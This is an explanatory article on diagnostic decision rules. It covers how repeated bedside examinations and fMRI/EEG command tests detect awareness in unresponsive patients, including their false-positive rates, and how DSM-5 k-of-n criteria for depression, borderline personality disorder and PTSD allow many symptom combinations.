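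This reassurance covers only occasional mistakes. If some vegetative patients fixate on bright objects by reflex, they would probably do so in the first round, be diagnosed as minimally conscious and leave the study, so the later rounds would produce no more such diagnoses than they did. Requiring two positive examinations would not help, because the reflex would be there again the next day. Repeated examinations can confirm that a patient shows a behaviour, but not that the behaviour requires awareness.

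Researchers have not settled on one way to combine repeated examinations. *Auditory Stimulation-Evoked Frontoparietal Theta Asymmetry for Subtype Classification and Long-Term Prognosis Prediction*, a study from October 2026, used the highest score from at least five examinations in a week, and Cui and colleagues used the highest of three. *Discriminative power of diverse nonlinear EEG dynamics across consciousness states*, from 2025, averaged the scores of three examinations on consecutive days. Averaging makes sense for tracking a score, but it dilutes a sign that appears on only one day, which the any-of rule is meant to catch.

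### Shorter scales

Many hospitals cannot manage five half-hour examinations. Under an any-of rule, an examiner can save time by leaving out signs that almost never occur alone. In the 282 patients from Liège, Wannez and colleagues found that pursuit, fixation and following commands together identified 91% of the minimally conscious patients. Adding the localisation of pain raised this to 97%, and adding automatic movements raised it to 99%. The full scale was again the reference standard, so these figures show how few patients the shorter list misses compared with the full scale.

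Researchers in Liège built a shorter scale on this result, the Simplified Evaluation of CONsciousness Disorders, or SECONDs. *SECONDs Administration Guidelines* lists six items that the examiner always tests and two that depend on the patient's other responses. The items run from arousal, worth 1 point, to functional communication, worth 8. Each score corresponds to one diagnosis: 1 means the patient is in a vegetative state, 2 to 5 minimally conscious "minus", 6 and 7 minimally conscious "plus", and 8 emerged from the minimally conscious state. The main score therefore cannot contradict the diagnosis, as it can on the CRS-R. Doctors who want to follow small changes can use a separate index from 0 to 100, which adds up points across the items.

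Russo and colleagues tested an Argentine version of SECONDs on 29 patients, with examiners who did not know each other's results. It took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 15 for the CRS-R, and the two scales gave the same diagnosis in 25 patients (kappa 0.75). When "minus" and "plus" were also distinguished, the diagnoses differed for five patients. SECONDs gave the higher diagnosis in three and the CRS-R in two, and the differences involved visual pursuit and following commands. The two examinations were 40 to 60 minutes apart, so some of these patients may have responded in one and not in the other.

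Bodien and Giacino offer another accelerated version in *CRSR-FAST Administration and Scoring Manual*, with the same categories of "minus", "plus" and "emerged". Shorter scales make it easier to examine a patient five times, but doctors still have to prepare each examination properly. *Optimizing Neurobehavioral Assessment for Patients with Disorders of Consciousness* proposed a checklist for this preparation in 2025. It lists factors that can distort the result, such as the examiner's inexperience and bias, the patient's condition and the surroundings.

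## Covert awareness and what to do when tests disagree

A patient who cannot move even their eyes will show none of the signs on the CRS-R, however often they are examined. Awareness without movement can also occur during surgery. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* reports that 0.15% of surgical patients are aware under general anaesthesia and remember it afterwards. Drugs that paralyse the muscles can keep these patients from reacting to pain. They can report the experience later, but a patient who stays unresponsive after a brain injury cannot.

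Since 2006 researchers have tested unresponsive patients with commands that need no movement, such as imagining a game of tennis, while recording their brain activity. They call it cognitive motor dissociation when a patient doesn't visibly follow any command but responds to commands on a brain scan or on EEG (electroencephalography, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp). Covert awareness is a wider category that also includes aware patients who cannot hear or understand the command, or cannot concentrate for long enough. *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that an international panel of experts preferred this broader term.

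### From the instruction to the cut-off

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are active. Researchers ask the patient in the scanner to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis, for about half a minute and then rest, and they repeat this several times. In a second task, they ask the patient to imagine walking through their home. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. Imagining the walk activates the parahippocampal place area and the posterior parietal cortex, which process information about places and space. Researchers then compare the patient's signal with that of healthy volunteers, as *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains.

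The computer divides the brain into thousands of small volumes and tests whether activity in each differs between imagery and rest. If it tested 50,000 volumes at the usual 5% significance level, about 2,500 would pass by chance even if the patient ignored the instruction. Researchers therefore choose the relevant regions in advance and count a response only if enough neighbouring volumes pass.

EEG is cheaper and works at the bedside. When healthy people imagine moving a hand, rhythms of 7 to 30 cycles per second usually weaken over the part of the brain that controls movement. Some researchers compare the strength of these rhythms at each electrode during commands and rest. Others use a classifier, a program that learns to tell two conditions apart. They set aside a few blocks of the recording, train the classifier on the rest, use it to predict the command for each trial in the blocks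 they set aside, and repeat this with other blocks. Suppose it classifies 60 of 100 trials of two commands correctly. If each trial were a separate coin toss, 60 or more correct answers would occur only 2.8% of the time, so the patient would pass a 5% cut-off.

### The first patients and a disputed EEG study

Adrian Owen and colleagues published the first case of covert awareness in 2006. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the patient as a 23-year-old woman still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. When she imagined playing tennis or walking through her home in the scanner, her brain activity was similar to that of healthy volunteers. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues published the first large study, in which about one patient in ten responded in the same way. One of them answered yes-or-no questions with one kind of imagery for "yes"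 and the other for "no".

In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues brought the method to the bedside, using EEG to test 16 vegetative patients. In some blocks they asked the patients to imagine moving a hand, and in others their toes. A classifier distinguished the EEG responses to the two commands better than chance in three patients.

Another group, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, obtained the data and came to a different conclusion in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*. They pointed out that the result depended entirely on the statistical model, because there was no outside standard for these patients. The model treated the trials as independent, but in all three positive patients they were not, probably because muscle activity and alertness drifted during the recording. Suppose the 100 trials come in ten blocks of ten, and drift gives the classifier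 an even chance of getting each block entirely right or entirely wrong. It would then get at least 60 trials right 38% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the trials were independent.

Using a method that did not assume independence, Goldfine and colleagues found no evidence of imagery in the three patients, while healthy volunteers still passed. The patients also lacked the usual weakening of rhythms. They concede that a classifier can pick up patterns that simpler comparisons miss, so their result removes the evidence for imagery but does not show that the patients did nothing. A later study, *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012), reported EEG evidence of attempted movement in a patient repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years, who was asked to try to move each hand between periods of rest.

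### Six centres and 353 patients

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest single study. Six specialised centres in several countries contributed data from 2006 to 2023 on 353 adults who had a CRS-R examination and a command test on fMRI, EEG or both within a week of each other. Half had traumatic injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months. The CRS-R examiners did not know the results of the brain tests. Two thirds of the patients had taken part in earlier studies, so this is only partly an independent test of those studies' findings.

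Of the 241 patients without visible command following or intelligible speech, 60 (25%) responded on at least one brain test. They tended to be younger than the others, were more likely to have a traumatic injury, and had usually been injured for longer. Among the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded. The other 32 responders were minimally conscious "minus", so doctors already had a sign that they were aware, such as their eyes following a mirror. For these patients, the brain test added evidence that they understood language. *Can she hear me?*, a review from May 2026, says that up to one in four patients with a vegetative diagnosis may respond, but the 25% above also counts the 101 patients who were minimally conscious "minus".

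The brain tests missed most of the patients who could follow commands. Of the 112 who visibly responded to commands or spoke intelligibly, only 43 (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. In both groups, the share who responded depended heavily on which tests the patients had.

| Tests performed | Responders without visible command following | Responders with visible command following |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
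| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Patients who had both tests counted as positive if they responded on either one. Under this rule, a second test can only add positive results, whether true or false. If 18% of patients test positive on fMRI and 13% on EEG, and the results are independent, about 29% will test positive on at least one (1 − 0.82 × 0.87 ≈ 0.29).

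The actual figure was 46%, and the any-of rule cannot explain all of it. Together, the two tests could find at most 18% + 13% = 31% of patients, and only if they never identified the same one. Some of the excess may be due to chance because the groups are small, but the patients who had both tests probably also differed from those who had one. The share of responders ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks and analyses. A centre that could run both tests may have attracted patients with better prospects, or tried more tasks on each patient. Bodien and colleagues counted the best result from each method and could not determine how many poorer results they had left out.

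*Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, by Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young, found similar effects in a later and larger collection of 94 studies with 2,652 patients, from a literature search up to September 2025. On tasks with commands, 31.5% of patients responded. Studies with more EEG sessions per patient found more responders, and studies with stricter cut-offs found fewer. The rate was higher with EEG (36%) than with fMRI (22%), but among patients with a single test in the six centres it was higher with fMRI, so neither method reliably finds more responders. The rate was lower in acute care, at 23%. Zarifkar, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, studied this group with a third technique, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull.

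### How little the tests agree

Bodien and colleagues report a kappa of 0.09 to 0.15 between the bedside examination and each brain test. If a response on either brain test counts as positive, the brain tests and the bedside examination agreed on command following in 224 of the 353 patients, or 63%. Chance alone would have produced 58% agreement, so kappa is only 0.14. In 69 of the 129 disagreements, the patient followed commands at the bedside but not in the brain tests. Bodien and colleagues suggest that the brain tests are harder, since the patient has to remember an instruction and concentrate on it for minutes, while a bedside command takes seconds.

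Agreement between fMRI and EEG was close to chance (kappa 0.02 to 0.04), and difficulty is a less convincing explanation for this. If neither test ever gave a false positive, every patient with a positive fMRI could follow commands, and the share of them who also responded on EEG would be the rate at which EEG detects that ability. A kappa near zero means that this share was hardly higher than the share of positive EEGs among all patients. If EEG is equally likely to detect any patient who can follow commands, the two shares can be that close only if almost all the patients could follow commands, including most of those with no visible response.

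More probably, either the two tests pick out different people, because someone who can imagine tennis may fail at the EEG task, or some of the positive results are false. Bodien and colleagues also mention fluctuating awareness, but fluctuations unrelated to which test is under way would make each test miss more patients without removing the association between the results. The estimate is imprecise because only 122 patients had both tests. The true kappa could be about 0.2, which would make it more plausible that the two are insensitive tests of the same ability.

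### From a brain response to awareness

The inference from a positive test to an aware patient has four premises:

1. The brain activity really differed between the periods with different instructions.
2. The difference arose because the patient carried out the instruction, and was not an automatic reaction to hearing it.
3. To carry out the instruction for that long, the patient had to understand it and intend to follow it.
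4. A patient who understands an instruction and intentionally follows it is aware.

The first premise fails if the result is a false positive. The Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators (2025), in *Covert Consciousness*, called for systematic validation of these tests, for example by running the analyses on recordings made without any task. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, did this with ten published EEG analyses. They took ordinary clinical recordings from 974 patients who had heard no such commands and marked the times when each test would have given them, so every positive result had to be false. Seven analyses were positive in at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three were positive in 14%, 22% and 23%. These three rates were similar in 730 new patients, and ranged from 12% to 27% in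 544 people who had been in a coma for about a day after cardiac arrest.

The 14% comes from a test in which the patient pays attention to touches at one place on the body and ignores the others. Its cut-off is effectively a k-of-n rule, because a positive result requires at least three correct predictions out of the program's ten. Each prediction has a one-in-eight chance of being right by guessing, so guessing would produce a positive result about 12% of the time if the predictions were independent. When the analysis ran seven times on the same patients and one positive run was enough, the share of false positives rose from 14.1% to 62.9%. The formula for repeated examinations, 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, predicts about 65%.

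The 22% comes from a rule for admitting patients to training with a brain-computer interface, which was never meant to diagnose them. The program tries many settings and time points and keeps the best result, which is often good by chance. When Gorenshtein and colleagues also required patients to pass a test against randomly shuffled labels, the rate fell to 2.3%. They also used the published description to program a second, separate version of the same analysis, which was positive in 96% of recordings, compared with 27% for the first version. A published method can evidently omit enough detail that two careful teams would reach opposite verdicts on most patients.

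Goldfine and others had published the analysis behind the 23% in 2011. It compares rhythms at each electrode and treats several estimates from the same command as independent. Goldfine and colleagues later criticised a similar assumption in Cruse's work. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected the 2011 analysis, it was positive in only 0.8% of the new patients without commands, but it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients imagined movements.

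Bodien and colleagues list the 2011 analysis among the methods their centres had tried on healthy volunteers, so some of their 60 responders could be false positives. A false-positive rate of 23% probably didn't apply to all their EEG tests, because only 13% of the patients with EEG alone responded, but it could still have applied at a single centre. Gorenshtein and colleagues also stress that they rebuilt most of the analyses from published descriptions and had no recordings from the original patients, so they cannot say that any particular patient was a false positive.

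Cruse's analysis from 2011 did better in this check. It was positive in about 2% of new recordings, although its cut-off implies 0.5%. At a rate of 2%, fewer than one in a hundred such studies would produce three or more false positives among 16 patients. This gives Cruse only limited support, because Gorenshtein and colleagues used the option that produced the fewest positive results wherever a publication left a choice open, and because Goldfine and colleagues had found the drift in the three patients' own recordings.

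The usual objection to the second premise is that hearing the word "tennis" might automatically activate brain areas for movement. Some patients' brains do process language without any evidence of awareness, and researchers classify these patients separately. Defenders of the tests reply that the activity lasts as long as the instruction requires, whereas a reaction to a single word should soon fade, and that different instructions activate different areas. This is a good reply for Owen's patient, whose brain activity differed between the two tasks and matched that of healthy people in each.

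The evidence that a patient followed a command is weaker when researchers compare one task only with rest. The corrected 2011 analysis distinguished imagery from rest in nearly all of the stroke sessions. But in another group of 47 patients with recent strokes, it distinguished imagery of the left hand from imagery of the right in only 4%. So a difference from rest may show only that the patient was doing something when the instruction came. That would be some evidence of awareness, but it doesn't establish that the patient followed the command.

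Bodien and colleagues support the third premise by pointing to the number of abilities the task requires. The patient needs to understand the words, hold them in memory, concentrate and persist, often for minutes in total. Nobody has shown that an unaware brain can't do all this, but no known reflex does.

The fourth premise moves from cognition to experience. *From detection to decision* points out that researchers normally check claims about consciousness against what people report, which is impossible here, and that the interpretation of a brain response depends on one's theory of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, the brain broadcasts conscious information widely, while integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far the system integrates information. A response might therefore be stronger evidence under one theory than the other. But doctors make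 the same assumption when they call a patient aware for squeezing a hand on request, so anyone who accepts that bedside sign has no special reason to reject the fourth premise for a brain response. The brain tests are more open to doubt mainly because of the first two premises, since an examiner can see a hand close but needs a statistical model to detect imagined tennis.

### Why a positive result counts for more than a negative one

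A negative brain test is weak evidence because many people who can follow commands fail it. The six centres had found responses in only 70% to 100% of healthy volunteers. In a separate set of recordings, Gorenshtein and colleagues found that one published analysis detected responses in only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients who had been asked to imagine moving a hand, though nobody could verify that they had tried. Young, Koch and Claassen (2025), in *An ethical framework to assess covert consciousness*, attribute the poor sensitivity to the demands of the tasks.

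A positive result can be strong evidence only if false positives are rare. The table uses the 38% sensitivity found in Bodien and colleagues' patients who visibly followed commands, and assumes that 20% of patients who don't visibly follow commands can do so covertly.

| False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | Chance of command following after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
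|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 | 91% | 13% |
| 5% | 7.7 | 66% | 14% |
| 23% | 1.7 | 29% | 17% |

A negative result lowers the chance from 20% to between 13% and 17% in every row. A positive result raises it to 91% with a very strict test but only to 29% with the uncorrected analysis from 2011. Bodien and colleagues say their centres chose strict methods and accepted more missed cases. That choice is sensible if doctors will act on positive results and ignore negative ones.

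A negative result is even weaker evidence against awareness in general than the table suggests. A patient who is deaf or can no longer understand speech may be fully aware but unable to pass. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* notes that most patients with a vegetative diagnosis have a negative scan. For these patients, the test does not change the diagnosis.

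### What the guidelines do with conflicting results

The European Academy of Neurology's 2020 guideline proposes that doctors combine the bedside examination, EEG-based techniques and functional brain imaging, and classify the patient by the highest level of consciousness that any of the three reveals. This extends the CRS-R's any-of rule from signs to whole tests. If doctors had applied the guideline to Bodien and colleagues' patients, the 28 responders in a coma or vegetative state would have counted as aware, and the 69 who followed commands only at the bedside would have kept their diagnoses. Keeping those 69 diagnoses is clearly right, because an examiner saw these patients respond, even though they failed a harder test.

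The European proposal also covers tests that don't ask patients to follow commands. *Covert consciousness*, by Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues, lists signs such as a complex electrical response to a magnetic pulse, and notes that researchers have interpreted each "to varying degrees" as evidence of consciousness. Accepting more kinds of evidence can help doctors correct more wrong diagnoses of unawareness, but false positives accumulate across different tests just as they do across repeated examinations. Researchers who use the composite as a reference standard for a new test would also carry its errors into their results.

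*The importance of instrumental assessment in disorders of consciousness* (Magnani, Barbadoro and colleagues, 2022) compares the European guideline with the American and British ones.

| Guideline | Position on brain tests for diagnosis |
|---|---|
| European Academy of Neurology, 2020 | Consider fMRI with commands for patients who follow none at the bedside (moderate evidence, weak recommendation) |
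| American Academy of Neurology, 2018 | Doctors may use imaging or electrical tests if repeated examinations leave doubt, or if something interferes with the examination (weak recommendation) |
| Royal College of Physicians, UK, 2020 | Not part of the standard assessment; use only in registered research, together with a formal bedside examination |

The strength of a recommendation does not always follow the strength of the evidence. The European guideline strongly recommends that doctors inspect an ordinary EEG by eye, although it rates the evidence as low, because this method seems to produce few false positives. It suggests limiting fMRI to research when the patient has no task to perform and, for example, only hears sounds. The choice of tests matters a great deal under an any-of rule, because one test with many false positives can make the composite unreliable however good the others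 are.

Magnani and colleagues think the three bodies differ partly because they used different rules for selecting and grading studies. The British group also considered the opinions of patients, families and professionals. Magnani and colleagues speculate that money and equipment may matter too, since the United States had 38.1 MRI scanners per million people and the United Kingdom had 6.1. They also found that none of the guidelines specifies which tests a doctor should choose for a particular patient.

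A rule that required fMRI and EEG to agree would remove many false positives, but because their kappa is near zero, it would also discard most of the responders. Another solution is to keep the any-of rule and make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Gorenshtein and colleagues tried this with the three analyses that had produced the most false positives. They set the cut-offs so that an unresponsive patient would have about a 5% chance of any false positive in five assessments. The 2011 analysis, which compares imagery with rest, still detected 95% of the stroke sessions and all of the healthy volunteers' sessions in a single assessment. The other two detected between 2% and 30%, so a hospital that repeated either of them five times would have to accept many more false positives or miss most of the patients it was looking for.

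## Psychiatric criteria that require some signs out of a list

Doctors can conclude from one sign that an unresponsive patient is aware because, as far as anyone knows, few unaware patients squeeze a hand on request. The signs of depression are much less specific. Plenty of healthy people sleep badly, feel tired or lose their appetite for two weeks, so an any-of rule would diagnose a large part of the population with depression, while an all-of rule would miss many people who need treatment. Psychiatrists therefore often use k-of-n rules. The best-known collection of these rules is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), now in its fifth edition, DSM-5.

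### Categories without a required feature

A category is monothetic if all its members must share one or more features, as every triangle must have three sides. Polythetic categories, such as metabolic syndrome, have no required feature. Suppose four animals have the features ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Any two of them share two features, but no feature occurs in all four. A rule requiring any three of the four features would group them together, while a rule requiring feature A would exclude the last animal.

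Biologists faced this choice long before psychiatrists did. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2009) describes how early experts defined species by a few essential features chosen in advance, an approach that later biologists rejected. A feature that seems essential may be missing in an animal that clearly belongs to the group. Snakes have no legs, for example, but their ancestry and the rest of their anatomy place them among the four-limbed vertebrates.

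Samuel Guze, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St. Louis, applied the same reasoning to mental disorders in the 1970s. He argued that psychiatrists can rarely define a disorder by one decisive feature, and that patients with the same disorder typically have a substantial proportion of their signs in common.

### How psychiatrists chose the lists and the numbers

Guze belonged to a small group that had already written such rules. In the 1950s psychoanalysts headed nearly every American department of psychiatry, and they generally viewed diagnosis negatively. Early studies found that two psychiatrists agreed about a patient's disorder hardly more often than by chance. In *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition of the DSM, wrote of the "sorry state of psychiatric diagnosis" in the 1960s.

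Eli Robins, Guze and their colleagues at Washington University wanted explicit criteria instead. In 1967 John Feighner, then a trainee, proposed reviewing the literature. The project grew into about nine months of meetings, and in 1972 the group published criteria for 14 disorders, which became known as the Feighner criteria. Specialists in joint diseases had used explicit criteria since the 1940s, and Guze, who had trained in internal medicine, probably knew them.

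For depression, Feighner's group started from a 1957 study by Cassidy and colleagues, which required a change of mood and at least six of ten other signs: slow thinking, poor appetite, constipation, insomnia, tiredness, loss of concentration, suicidal thoughts, weight loss, reduced interest in sex, and agitated behaviour such as pacing. The group dropped constipation because most constipated people are not depressed. They added guilt because the old list emphasised physical complaints, and widened insomnia to include sleeping too much. They also merged poor appetite with weight loss, which they saw as parts of the same change. The new rule for definite depression required low mood and at least five of eight signs.

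The well-known story that the first threshold for depression was chosen because it sounded right is substantially true. The psychiatrist Dennis Charney tracked down Cassidy and asked how he had settled on six signs out of ten. Cassidy answered, "It sounded about right." The evidence is Charney's recollection in 2009, decades after the conversation, and it concerns the 1957 rule rather than the present one. But Spitzer gave a similar account of the later threshold of five. Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) quotes him saying "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much."

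Feighner's group had also not compared requiring five signs with requiring four or six. As far as historians have found, they had not tested the six months of illness they required for schizophrenia either, or their rule that alcoholism needs signs from three of four groups. They had better evidence for the signs themselves. Their criteria for hysteria used 32 of the 39 symptoms that an earlier comparison had found to be significantly more common in 50 women with the diagnosis than in 50 healthy women. For alcoholism, they left out how much and how often a person drank because a check of 96 earlier cases had shown that no diagnosis depended on it.

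Spitzer and his colleague Jean Endicott worked with Robins to extend the criteria to more disorders. Spitzer then persuaded the task force for DSM-III (1980) to use explicit criteria throughout the manual, although one member wanted them used only in research. The main aim was reliability, and even an arbitrary threshold can help with that. If one doctor diagnoses depression at three signs and another at seven, they will disagree about many patients even when they observe the same signs. Any shared threshold removes that disagreement, but agreeing on five doesn't show that five is better than four. *A Descriptive Analysis of Minor Depression* cites a twin study in which having five or more symptoms predicted depression a year later no better than having three or four.

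### Three current rules

The nine signs of major depression in DSM-5 are:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in appetite or weight
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowed movement
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble concentrating or deciding
9. thoughts of death or suicide

The first two are the core symptoms, and a patient needs at least one of them. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke and Spitzer, 2002) describes a questionnaire built on this list. Most signs count if they have bothered the patient on more than half the days of the past two weeks, so each sign must meet its own threshold before it counts toward the overall one.

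Borderline personality disorder also requires five signs out of nine, but no particular sign is required. The signs are frantic efforts to avoid abandonment, unstable relationships, an unstable sense of self, impulsiveness, self-harm or suicidal behaviour, rapid changes of mood, a chronic feeling of emptiness, intense anger, and, under stress, brief paranoia or dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). Impulsiveness counts only if it appears in at least two areas that could harm the patient, such as spending and driving.

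The criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) divide 20 signs into four groups and require a minimum number from each, so they combine four k-of-n rules into one all-of rule.

| | Major depression | Borderline personality disorder | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs required | 5 of 9, including depressed mood or loss of interest | any 5 of 9 | 1 of 5 for intrusion (such as flashbacks), 1 of 2 for avoidance, 2 of 7 for changes in thinking and mood, 2 of 6 for arousal |
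| Time | the same two weeks | a lasting pattern since early adulthood | more than a month |
| Other conditions | distress or impairment; a change from before; no drug, other illness or psychotic disorder that explains the episode; no past mania | a pattern that appears in many situations | exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, actual or threatened; distress or impairment; no drug or other illness that explains the signs |

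The conditions in the last two rows must be met however many signs a person has, like the antibody test for lupus. A person with all nine signs of depression for ten days does not qualify, and neither does a person with all 20 signs of PTSD after a divorce. Some of these conditions are much vaguer than the count. Allsopp, Read and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneity in psychiatric diagnostic classification*, point out that most diagnoses require "clinically significant" distress or impairment, but that DSM-5 does not define "clinically significant". Two doctors can therefore agree on every sign and still reach different diagnoses because one thinks the patient is coping.

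### Counting the combinations

The number of ways to choose five or more signs out of nine is the sum of the ways to choose exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine:

126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

This is the number of combinations that satisfy the rule for borderline personality disorder. For depression, one has to subtract the combinations without a core symptom, which draw all their signs from the other seven:

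21 + 7 + 1 = 29, and 256 − 29 = 227

The core requirement is easy to misread. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* states that a patient needs both core symptoms, which would leave only 99 combinations.

For PTSD, one counts the combinations within each group and multiplies them. A group of n signs has 2ⁿ subsets. If the rule requires at least one sign, the empty subset drops out, and if it requires two, the n subsets with a single sign drop out as well:

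- intrusion, at least 1 of 5: 2⁵ − 1 = 31
- avoidance, at least 1 of 2: 2² − 1 = 3
- thinking and mood, at least 2 of 7: 2⁷ − 1 − 7 = 120
- arousal, at least 2 of 6: 2⁶ − 1 − 6 = 57

Under DSM-5, 636,120 combinations of signs (31 × 3 × 120 × 57) meet the criteria for posttraumatic stress disorder. The previous edition, DSM-IV, had 17 signs in three groups and required at least one of five, three of seven and two of five, which allowed 79,794 combinations (31 × 99 × 26). *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports both totals and treats the eightfold increase as evidence that the category has become more amorphous.

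But the rule itself is no looser than before. Each extra sign doubles the number of possible combinations, so 17 signs allow 131,072 and 20 signs allow 1,048,576. Under DSM-IV, 60.9% of the possible combinations satisfied the rule, and under DSM-5 60.7% do. Nearly all of the increase in qualifying combinations comes from the longer list. A total like 636,120 is a poor measure of how easy it is to get a diagnosis, because splitting one sign into two would raise it.

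The totals for depression depend just as much on how finely one divides the signs. Three of the nine have opposite versions: appetite or weight may go up or down, sleep may be too short or too long, and movement may be agitated or slow. If these count as different signs, the 227 combinations become 945. *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* gives a total of 16,400 when all the alternatives within each sign are included.

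The rule also determines how little two patients can have in common. If each has the minimum of k signs out of n, they must share at least 2k − n, or none if that number is negative. For five out of nine, the minimum is one. Two invented patients with major depression show how this can happen:

| | Patient C | Patient D |
|---|---|---|
| Core symptom | depressed mood | loss of interest |
| Other signs | poor appetite, agitation, fatigue, **insomnia** | guilt, poor concentration, suicidal thoughts, **sleeping too much** |

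The only sign they share is a change in sleep, and one sleeps too little while the other sleeps too much. Two people with PTSD need not share any signs, because each group of signs is large enough for both people to meet its minimum with different ones. This was already true under DSM-IV.

Pairs of patients who share one sign or none are rare, however. If all 227 combinations for depression were equally common, about 0.8% of randomly chosen pairs of patients would share only one sign. For PTSD, about one pair in 4,000 would share none. Overlap is usually greater because most combinations contain more signs than the minimum. Two people who each have seven of nine signs, for example, must share at least five.

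### Are these categories too mixed to be scientific?

In 1968 the psychologist Donald Bannister called schizophrenia a "semantic Titanic", as Allsopp and colleagues recount. His complaint was that people can belong to a disjunctive category, one defined by "this or that", without having anything in common, which in his view made such categories too primitive for science. The DSM still contains many of them. Allsopp and colleagues cite a count in which 58.3% of the diagnoses in DSM-5 allow two people to qualify without sharing a symptom, down from 64% in the edition before. Social phobia can occur in only one combination, but panic disorder can occur in almost 24,000. (The rule for panic disorder requires at least four of 13 bodily and mental signs of a panic attack, which gives 7,814 combinations, followed by worry about further attacks, a change in behaviour, or both, which multiplies the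 total by three.)

Allsopp and colleagues are more concerned with how these categories affect research. If childhood sexual abuse contributes to hearing voices in particular, a study that compares people with and without a schizophrenia diagnosis may obscure the connection, because many people with the diagnosis don't hear voices. Treatment guidelines are usually organised by diagnosis too, although psychiatrists often choose drugs for specific symptoms.

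Bannister's logical objection is too strong, because it would also rule out metabolic syndrome and the older criteria for lupus. Rheumatologists regard kidney inflammation and mouth ulcers in lupus as effects of the same disturbance of the immune system, so patients who share few signs can still have the same disease. A list of signs can be mixed because the same condition produces different signs in different people. According to the National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, critics who infer from the variety of signs that there is no single disorder confuse the criteria with the disorder they measure.

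For most mental disorders, though, psychiatrists have no test like the antibody test to show what patients with different signs have in common. The reply therefore weakens the objection but provides no evidence for the disorder. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from finding that the signs rise and fall together or that patients have similar outcomes.

### Which combinations real patients have

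A rule may allow hundreds of thousands of combinations that nobody has. In the earliest large count for depression, Fried and Nesse found more than 1,000 different symptom combinations among 3,703 patients in an American treatment study, and concluded in 2015 that depression was not a consistent syndrome. They must have divided the signs more finely than the DSM does, because nine signs that are either present or absent can form only 512 combinations, including those with too few signs for a diagnosis. Splitting patients into subtypes has not reduced this variety much. In *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, 348 patients who met the criteria for the "atypical" form still had 217 different profiles of depressive symptoms.

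Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, examined how often each combination of signs occurs. They first simulated a fictitious disorder that had five signs and required two for a diagnosis. They generated 500 people in each of 100 runs, varying how common the signs were and how strongly they were correlated. They then counted combinations in four real American samples totaling 155,474 people: 41,543 assessed for PTSD, 46,259 for depression, 63,742 for anxiety and 3,930 for schizophrenia.

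A few combinations were very common and most were rare, both in the simulation and in the real samples. The most common 1% of combinations accounted for between 33.1% and 78.6% of people, depending on the sample. The depression sample had 222 combinations, so roughly two of them covered at least a third of the people in it. Of these combinations, 201 each occurred in less than 1% of people. For PTSD, 99.8% of combinations were that rare.

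Much of this pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose each of the nine signs of depression occurs in 80% of patients, independently of the others. The probability of having all nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The probability of having one particular set of exactly five is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁴, or about 0.05%, so having all nine is more than 250 times as common. If signs also tend to occur together, as they do in real patients, the distribution is even more uneven.

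This answers the argument from the number of possible combinations, since most of the 636,120 ways to have PTSD occur in few people or none. But it doesn't show that the disorders are real. Spiller and colleagues found the same pattern for a disorder they had made up, so the pattern can't distinguish a real disorder from an arbitrary list of signs that happen to go together.

The common combinations may also be less informative than they seem. Three of the four samples came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and 78% of all participants were men. The department's patients are probably more severely ill than most people with these diagnoses, and a common combination among severely ill patients may include most of the signs on the list. National Elf Service adds that the diagnoses came from questionnaires, not interviews. The method also exaggerates variety by treating two people who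 share eight of nine signs as no more alike than two who share one.

Another analysis of the same kind of data, published in 2022, covered 286,645 people in five samples, one each for PTSD, depression, anxiety, schizophrenia and burnout. A few combinations of symptoms were again common, but most occurred fewer than five times in a sample. The researchers judged the diagnoses more harshly than the previous analysis had, concluding that this much variety casts doubt on their use for finding biomarkers (biological measures that indicate a condition) and developing targeted treatments. They favoured the Research Domain Criteria, a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that organises research around functions such as fear or attention instead of diagnoses.

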